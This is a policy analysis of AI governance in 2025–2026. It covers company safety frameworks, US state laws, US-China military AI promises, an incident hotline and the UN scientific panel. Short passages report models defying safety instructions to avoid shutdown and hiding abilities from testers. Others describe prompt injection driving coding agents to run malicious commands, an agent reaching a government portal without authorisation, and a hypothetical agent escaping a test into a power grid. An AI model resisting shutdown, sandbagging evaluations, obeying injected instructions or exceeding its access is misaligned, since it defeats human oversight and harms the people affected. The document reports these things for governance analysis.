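In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had published nothing suitable: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices such as phones.

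METR also recorded what each framework contains, so the frameworks can be checked against the companies' strongest promise, which was to stop both development and deployment if they could not control the risks. Nine of the 12 frameworks gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six gave both, and they belonged to Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. About a third of the signatories therefore had a policy that matched the promise, at least on paper.

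By July 2026 most of those six had backed away from it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced binding commitments with industry-wide recommendations that it does not promise to follow alone. The Index did not grade the other two companies, G42 and Microsoft.

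Some of the companies said their decision to pause would depend on what competitors did. They face the same problem as two states racing each other, so their retreat does not prove bad faith. It does suggest that individual promises to stop are unlikely to last when rivals are free to continue, which is an argument for a rule that covers all the companies.

The frameworks have also done poorly in reviews of their quality. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same 12 documents on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A common weakness was wording such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether a company kept its commitment.

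These scores are low partly because the standard is high. Aviation has had decades of accidents to learn from, and it would be unreasonable to expect a two-year-old practice to match it. It may be fairer to compare each company with the best commitments AI companies have already made. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the strongest existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. They assessed written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes.

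The Index looked at practice more broadly. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to early June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts told Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) to publish a full safety framework, which both companies had promised to do two years earlier.

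These grades cover matters the companies never promised in Seoul, such as whistleblower protection, so they don't measure compliance directly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral replied that the method penalises companies that release their models openly, because customers of those companies add their own safety controls. That may be a good objection to the grade, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published a framework.

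An earlier set of promises had similar results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on commitments they made to the US government starting in 2023. The six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%. The association's guidance may help its members comply, or the association may attract companies that already take safety seriously.

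### How safety frameworks became law

Companies kept their promises poorly, but lawmakers made one of those promises a legal duty. Companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, and the Seoul commitments spread the practice. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

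New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect in January 2027, follow the same approach. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and New York within 72 hours, and both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits would fill the biggest gap in the voluntary system, which is that outsiders can read a company's framework but can't see whether staff follow it.

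This is good evidence that soft law can be a step towards binding rules. The frameworks gave lawmakers a format to copy, and companies that had already published one could hardly claim doing so was impossible.

But the California law lets companies decide most of what their frameworks say, including the thresholds they have to describe. If a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to promise less. Anthropic's retreat came a month after the California law took effect, but the timing alone doesn't show that the law caused it. The laws also mostly affect companies that were publishing frameworks anyway. Five of the six signatories that METR listed as having published nothing suitable are based outside the United States.

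### Why the military promises have not hardened

No international declaration on military AI has become binding. Ideas from the REAIM summits reached the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions aren't binding either. The Geneva group on autonomous weapons has drafted a text, but its legal force remains undecided. The main European laws on AI exempt the armed forces, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons.

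The difference is mostly one of legal authority. California can impose duties on companies that do business there without their consent. No outside legislature can do this to the United States or China, so a promise between governments becomes binding only if they agree to a treaty. A national parliament could bind its own army, but it would restrict its own side while rivals stayed free, and it would have to enforce the law on largely secret activities.

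Limits on frontier AI could take either path. National laws can do much to make companies test their models and report accidents, without waiting for an international agreement. A limit on what governments may build, or one that must hold in both the United States and China, has the same problem as the military declarations.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a new international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". Britain hopes to conclude it in 2027, when it chairs the G20 group of major economies. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

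- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement doesn't specify whether the compact would be binding or which states would have to join. The G20 brings together the important governments, including the United States, China and Russia, but it normally works by consensus, so any of them can weaken the text. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable as obstacles.

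The guardrails are about as general as the Bletchley Declaration. Under the guardrail on incidents, developers should be "quick", whereas California and New York already set deadlines. More detail may follow, because Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The third guardrail, checks by independent experts, is the most promising, because neither the summit declarations nor the Seoul commitments assigned anyone to check. But the experts would check developers, and the plan includes no check on how governments use AI in their own armed forces.

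The compact could also delay binding rules in Britain. The government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure in Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting makes some sense if separate national rules would conflict. But the American states passed their laws without an international agreement, and Britain could likewise require companies operating there to publish frameworks and accept audits. If it waits for the G20 and the talks stall, the compact will have taken the place of a law that Britain could have passed alone.

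## Narrow agreements between the United States and China

Britain needs the whole G20 to agree to its compact, but the United States and China have been making smaller promises about AI to each other. The simplest are narrow commitments, which have few parties, prohibit one act and create no new institution. Some supporters of limits hope that a series of these will eventually lead to a broad agreement.

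### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the best-known narrow commitment on 16 November 2024, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting, and both reported that the presidents had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The presidents also called for prudence in developing military AI but named no particular system.

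The statement is only an unsigned political commitment, and neither government promised to show the other how it is complying. Still, the matching sentences suggest that officials had agreed on the wording, which makes the commitment hard to deny.

The Lima statement clearly covers only one of the steps that lead to a launch, the leader's decision. Before that, satellites and radars detect something, officers and software judge whether it is an attack, and advisers present options. Afterward, crews carry out the order. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Petrov was not deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, so a government could replace an officer in his position with software and still keep the Lima promise.

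The United States had already gone further on its own. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision, which would cover at least some early-warning and advisory work.

Little followed from the Lima statement. The two governments had held their first official talks on AI in Geneva that May. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes those talks as more like "setting up the table" than producing results. A planned second round had not taken place when Biden left office in January 2025.

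### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The next agreement to talk came 18 months after Lima. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed on a dialogue between their governments about AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In September, economic officials met in New York and discussed early warnings of AI threats (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism during that month's trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

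During Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed on a standing dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, and on a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical, but the White House called the technology "Super Intelligence" and promised another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government wrote "AI" and "in November 2026". The White House had announced that both sides would use the new name, so either China had not really agreed to this, or it did not take the agreement very seriously.

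China's foreign ministry said the United States and China would sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped the AI dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also expected the governments to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

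Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also counted this among the trip's major achievements, according to the Reuters report on the interview, which AsiaOne published as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

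The Chinese account is different. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, describes Xi as urging both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The report presents this as Xi's position rather than something both leaders accepted, and it does not mention a military agreement. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

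Bessent may have presented a general remark as a military agreement, or the Chinese government may have preferred not to publicise one. In 2024 both governments included the nuclear promise in their own accounts. The Shenzhen principle is broader than that promise but much less well established.

It is also unclear whether any session of the dialogue has taken place since September. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that it would advance the dialogue, but neither his interview nor the Xinhua report mentions a separate November session. The two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

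Trump and Xi also met Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen for more than an hour. The Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) reported that they discussed nuclear arms. EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026) reported that the meeting produced general language on nuclear risks but no specific steps. Trump and Xi are due to meet once more this year, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

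### What the Shenzhen principle would forbid

Bessent gave two versions of the principle, which are not equivalent. The first covers "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The table shows how both versions, and the Lima statement, would apply to some possible cases.

| Would it forbid this? | Lima statement, 2024 | Bessent's first version | Bessent's second version |
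| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software orders a nuclear launch by itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software wrongly reports an attack, and a president orders a launch | No | No | No |
| Software starts a bombing campaign by itself | No | Yes | Yes |
| An officer launches drones that choose their own targets | No | Yes, if choosing a target is a military decision | No |
| A ship's gun fires automatically at a missile | No | Yes, read literally | No |
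| Military software attacks a power grid's computers by itself | No | Yes | Only if this counts as a major operation |

Read literally, the first version would forbid weapons that the US Navy has used for decades, so Bessent probably didn't mean it that way. Under the second, an army could use almost any autonomous weapon as long as a person had ordered the operation. Both versions require only that a person be "involved", which is weaker than control. An officer who approves a list of targets after a few seconds would count as involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the principle would work.

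### Shenzhen and Geneva in the same week

Bessent gave his interview on the last scheduled day of the Geneva conference, where the United States was opposing a mandate for binding rules on autonomous weapons among 128 states. Accepting a principle of human involvement alongside China, its main rival, is much less contradictory if Bessent's second version is the right one. In that version, his principle covers who starts an operation, while the Geneva draft covers how a weapon selects targets.

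The absence of a legal duty probably explains most of the rest, since the United States wants only a non-binding text in Geneva and the Shenzhen principle is also non-binding. The lack of verification explains less, because a CCW protocol would not have provided for inspections either.

The United States did not want a treaty, so other countries' vetoes, such as Russia's, do not explain its position. Meeting China alone does have another advantage, since no third government can press for stronger wording or later ask what the two countries have done to carry it out. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In Shenzhen, Trump again warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews,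 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*).

In a bilateral promise, each country also gets a commitment from the other. If the United States joined a weapons protocol and China stayed out, only the United States would have to comply.

Shenzhen involved neither legal duties nor other countries, so it is hard to tell which of the two the United States objects to more. An offer of a two-country treaty on human involvement would test this. If the United States accepted, its main objection to the Geneva talks would seem to be the other participants.

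### The Cold War hotline as a precedent

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people have compared the new incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", which was in fact a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. The two governments agreed to set it up on 20 June 1963, after American officials had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's messages during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They preferred written messages because these give leaders time to think and leave less room for mistranslation.

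The hotline proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders, who could see the aircraft, might have misread their purpose.

An AI channel could help in the same way. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent breaks out of a test and enters the network of an American power company. American officials would see an intrusion from China. A message saying that it was an accident might stop them from retaliating, but only if several things happened first:

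1. The company would have to notice what its agent had done. Johnson knew where his aircraft were, but a developer may not know where its model is.
2. The company would have to tell its government quickly.
3. The Chinese government would have to admit the accident to a rival.
4. American officials would have to believe the message, although a government behind a deliberate attack could send the same one.

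The last step is probably the hardest. The message would be more convincing if it included technical details that helped the victim shut the agent out, since an attacker would be reluctant to reveal them.

Such accidents are plausible. ChinaTechNews' September article describes an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026. Stan notes that the White House has not specified what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz adds that nobody knows what notifications each side would give. The lack of a definition is a bigger problem for reporting incidents than for asking questions about them, because each government can decide that its own accidents do not count.

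China's record with other hotlines is a further concern. In August 2022 it suspended several military channels because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The following February, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China has treated contact partly as a favour it can withdraw when relations are bad, which is when a crisis channel matters most. By contrast, American and Soviet operators sent each other test messages every hour, regardless of politics.

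### Whether small steps lead to larger ones

The argument for starting small is that governments can agree to a narrow commitment quickly because it requires little of them. Keeping that commitment gives officials working contacts and some trust in each other, which should make a larger agreement easier. The history gives this argument only modest support.

The most encouraging case is from 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the test ban treaty within seven weeks of the hotline agreement. The hotline may have improved the mood, but the treaty could well have happened without it. The two governments had been negotiating about a test ban since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them into wanting both agreements.

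The United States and China made similar agreements in 1998. They agreed on a direct telephone link between their presidents, and in June Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin promised not to aim nuclear missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could verify the promise, and crews could have restored the old targets within minutes. Twenty-eight years later, the two countries still have no treaty limiting their nuclear weapons. The 1998 promise is probably the closer precedent, because it involved the same two countries and was just as hard to verify.

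The record on AI since 2024 fits either view. If Bessent is right, the promise has expanded from nuclear weapons to all major military operations. But talks lapsed between the two promises, a different American president made the second, and it is less clearly recorded than the first.

Narrow deals succeed largely because they leave each country's advantages alone, so agreement on an incident channel is little evidence that the two countries would agree to a cap on training. The channel would not reduce the United States' lead in AI, whereas a cap could eliminate it. Even in the interview about Shenzhen, Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. The US government had tightened its chip controls that Monday.

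The exchange on testing is more promising because it could change what the governments want, as well as how much they trust each other. American and Chinese testers could use it to run the joint experiments that might convince both governments of the danger.

### Promises that cost nothing

A common objection to narrow commitments is that states rule out only what they never planned to do. This objection applies to the Lima statement, which probably changed neither country's plans.

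One reply is that even an empty promise keeps people talking, and that they will need those contacts in a crisis. Material published by CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that rivals could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation, and argues for keeping channels open even while the two powers compete. This is a good argument for channels but a weaker one for promises, because governments can open channels without making such promises, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their 1963 hotline agreement, which did not limit any weapon.

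A promise can still give officials something specific to discuss. After Lima, American and Chinese officials could reasonably ask each other whether their software filters warnings of an attack before an officer sees them. But they have to meet to do so, and another Tsinghua CISS publication notes that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the renewed dialogue. It also warns that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue.

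In Miami, the two presidents could make the existing commitments more useful without creating a new institution. They could list the incidents that each side must report, name offices that are staffed at all hours, and start regular test messages. They could also extend the Lima promise to early warning, so that a person must check any computer report of a nuclear attack before it reaches either leader. This check would slow their armed forces somewhat, so agreeing to it would be better evidence of restraint than another general statement about human control.

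## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI

The talks between the United States and China don't include the other 191 members of the United Nations, most of which can't test a frontier model themselves. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which should give every government the same basic facts and a place to discuss them. Neither body can negotiate a treaty. The weapons talks in Geneva were similarly limited, and governments there spent a decade building a shared understanding without a mandate to turn it into binding rules.

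### What governments set up

Governments promised both bodies in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement of September 2024. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), passed without a vote. It gives the panel 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. The panel publishes one report a year summarising existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and can add shorter briefs on single subjects. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can write that current safeguards are failing but can't recommend a law. The panel has no power to inspect a company or demand its data.

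The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, academics and campaign groups. Its two co-chairs write a summary afterwards. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* describes the Dialogue as a discussion forum that will not produce binding outputs.

Military AI is outside the remit of both the panel and the Dialogue. The preamble to the resolution says that their activities "are limited to the non-military domain". Governments tightened this wording during negotiations. In the June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the limit applied only to the resolution itself, and the July draft extended it to everything the two bodies do. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) raises the question of how dual-use technology would fit. So far the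 panel has studied the technology but not how militaries use it. For example, it has reported on how well AI models find flaws in software, a skill that both armies and banks could use. But a government that fears a rival's military laboratory is cutting corners will learn little from the panel.

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 places on the panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and more than 70 members did not vote. Russia, China and many American allies voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

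The United States had asked for the vote, and its delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing links to Russian state institutions. The panel has two American and two Chinese members.

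### The report of July 2026

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its findings on 1 July, as the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). They cover seven domains:

- AI science and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
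- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The panel's main finding on risk is that AI is improving faster than people can measure or govern it. The panel cites laboratory tests in which models broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, so a model could hide a dangerous ability until after its release. The panel found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. AI agents also create new security weaknesses. Attackers who hid instructions in material that coding agents read got widely used agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

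The panel also reports that an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their pictures turned into sexualised deepfakes. On biological weapons, it says that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make and use engineered pathogens, but that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood.

The panel calls the central difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they make costly decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks get 3.3 to 8 times longer between annual reports. The panel also reports that AI agents beat human researchers at some research tasks lasting up to two hours, and adds that this result is a minimum because models have improved since.

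Acting before there is enough evidence can also do harm. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) worry that the panel's emphasis on the failings of existing rules could push governments into reckless measures. Their example is from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department made Anthropic disable two models worldwide, then reversed the decision after 18 days.

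The panel considers the dilemma serious but not insurmountable. It lists possible responses, including reporting accidents, tracking how models behave after release, and giving trusted outside testers deeper access. These would produce evidence sooner, but only if companies agree to share information or governments force them to.

The panel's own evidence has the same weakness. The panel warns that developers largely design the tests of their own models, but Tucker and colleagues point out that it relies heavily on figures from developers and groups close to them. It could hardly avoid this, since its job is to summarise existing research. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had warned that emphasising peer-reviewed work would leave out the newest information, which companies keep to themselves.

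### What the first Dialogue produced

The panel presented its report at the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. At the opening, Guterres again called for controls on autonomous weapons, although the subject is outside the Dialogue's remit.

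The organisers had spent six months collecting over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group whose first priority was capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack computing power, skills and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. Many governments may therefore come to UN talks on AI more to gain a share of the technology than to limit it.

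The co-chairs published their summary in September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which they saw views converging:

- AI has great promise as well as wide-ranging effects on society.
- Gaps in computing power and skills hold many countries back.
- Developers and governments must protect human rights, especially those of children.
- No government or company can govern AI alone.

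Civil society groups had asked for red lines in the summary, including one on AI that uses lethal force, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. None of the four points limits what anyone may build or do. The co-chairs also acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

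The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. Their task is harder than that of the first co-chairs because they must also hold consultations at which governments agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. The UN draft of July 2025 had called for "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration". By August, the text called for "consultations" instead and no longer mentioned a declaration. Fifteen months later, the weapons conference in Geneva also dropped the word "negotiate".

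The common understandings will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The Assembly may also decide then whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue. Tanner and colleagues note that the Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more meeting.

### How they compare with the weapons group

The table sets both bodies beside the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons.

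| | Weapons group (GGE) | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Officials from any of the 128 CCW states | 40 experts in a personal capacity | All UN members, with companies, academics and campaign groups |
| Mandate | Draft an instrument by the end of 2028 | Summarise research on non-military AI | Discuss cooperation on non-military AI |
| Decision rule | Consensus | None in the resolution; the first report claims "broad consensus" | None for the summary, which the co-chairs write; governments must agree on the 2027 understandings |
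| Output | Guiding principles in 2019, a draft text in 2026 | A yearly report and short briefs | A yearly summary |
| Link to negotiation | Writes the text; states decide its legal force later | Reports to the Dialogue | Feeds into the 2027 review; no negotiation planned |

Unlike in the weapons group, no government can block the panel's findings. Russia or the United States could object to a paragraph about loss of control but couldn't remove it. However, the panel is further from a treaty than the weapons group was even in its early years. The group's officials in Geneva could at least make recommendations to the states that would have to sign a treaty, and they have been drafting them since 2024. The panel's findings go to a discussion forum, whose conclusions go to a review of a non-binding agreement.

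Over the decade in Geneva, delegates settled what words such as "identify" meant, which helped them produce a draft that most could accept. This suggests that shared understanding makes a negotiation quicker once governments have decided to hold one, but it did not make opponents of a treaty want to start negotiating.

### The climate panel as a precedent

Both critics and supporters call the new body an "IPCC for AI", after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and the optimistic case rests largely on that comparison. The UN's weather and environment agencies created the IPCC in 1988, and it issued its first report in August 1990. That December the General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate treaty, which governments adopted in May 1992. The IPCC's second report preceded the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, and its fifth preceded the Paris Agreement of 2015. Many governments already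 wanted a treaty in 1990, so the science was only one cause. But the reports gave negotiators a common set of facts, and governments that had approved those facts found it awkward to deny them later.

The record on results is weaker. Global carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half since 1990, and the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol although it had the same reports as every other country.

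The two panels also work very differently. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that governments help choose the questions the IPCC examines, review its drafts and approve its summaries. Each cycle of IPCC reports takes six to seven years, which allows thorough checking. AI would change greatly in that time, so the AI panel reports every year, with much less review.

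The ozone treaty may be a better model than the climate one because its members use scientific reports to make binding decisions. Under the Montreal Protocol, scientific panels report at least every four years, and the members can then tighten the limits on chemicals already covered. If they can't reach consensus, they can adopt the new limits by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer members, and those limits bind all members. An AI treaty could use a panel in the same way to update a compute threshold, but governments would have to agree on the treaty first.

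### Whether evidence was what the weapons talks lacked

When the panel's report came out, Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). Sceptics could reply that the governments discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva also knew the risks. Russia and the United States still opposed a treaty when the draft was nearly complete. A scientific panel could have told them more about how often drones mistake tractors for tanks, but this probably wouldn't have changed either country's position, because both wanted to keep the weapons.

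The ban on blinding lasers is a partial counterexample. An expert estimate of how long rich countries would keep their lead helped win over militaries, because it gave them information about their own interests.

This kind of evidence could matter more for frontier AI, because a government's interest in restraint depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. If the panel could narrow the range of credible estimates, it might change some governments' minds. Its first report does not do this. The executive summary warns of possible "catastrophic outcomes" without estimating how likely they are.

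The optimistic case therefore holds only if real doubt about the danger is part of what stops governments from acting, the United States and China trust the panel, and someone opens a negotiation in which the findings can be used. The sceptical case depends on whether the leading powers mainly want an advantage that no finding would persuade them to give up. The American speech in February supports the sceptics. The delegate complained that the UN was trying to regulate technologies that will decide "economic and strategic competition", and better science can't answer that objection. China's vote for the panel is weak evidence either way, since the panel can't restrict anything China does.

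### Whether the panel can stay out of politics

Some critics already doubt the panel's independence. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and did not publish its members' individual interests. They also find that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research of some prominent members, but they stress that none of this is evidence of capture.

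The panel's reply is that its members are independent, and each has promised not to take instructions from a government or anyone else. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Ressa told governments that the panel was accountable "to evidence rather than to politics or profit", according to a UN transcript.

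This reply addresses direct orders but not subtler influences, such as who is on the panel and which subjects they put first. Avoiding recommendations also gives only limited protection. If the panel finds that nobody can reliably control advanced AI agents, the policy implications will be obvious, and a government that dislikes them will probably attack the finding.

While governments were setting up the panel, developing countries wanted states to have a modest role in guiding its work, and richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which lets them weaken the wording but also makes the result harder for them to disown. The AI panel can publish without government approval, but no government has endorsed its findings.

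More openness about disagreement would help with both problems. The panel described its report as a "broad consensus" that no member had to endorse in full, so a reader can't tell whether 39 members or only 25 accept the findings on loss of control. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish competing views and state how confident it is in each finding. This would make the report harder to dismiss as the opinion of the panel's best-known members, and more useful to a government trying to judge the size of the risk.

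Governments could also ask the panel more specific questions. At the Paris conference in 2015 they invited the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5 degrees of warming, and its 2018 report led many of them to adopt stricter targets. In May 2027 they could ask the AI panel to estimate how likely developers are to lose control of an advanced model, and how long a country that leads in AI can expect to stay ahead.
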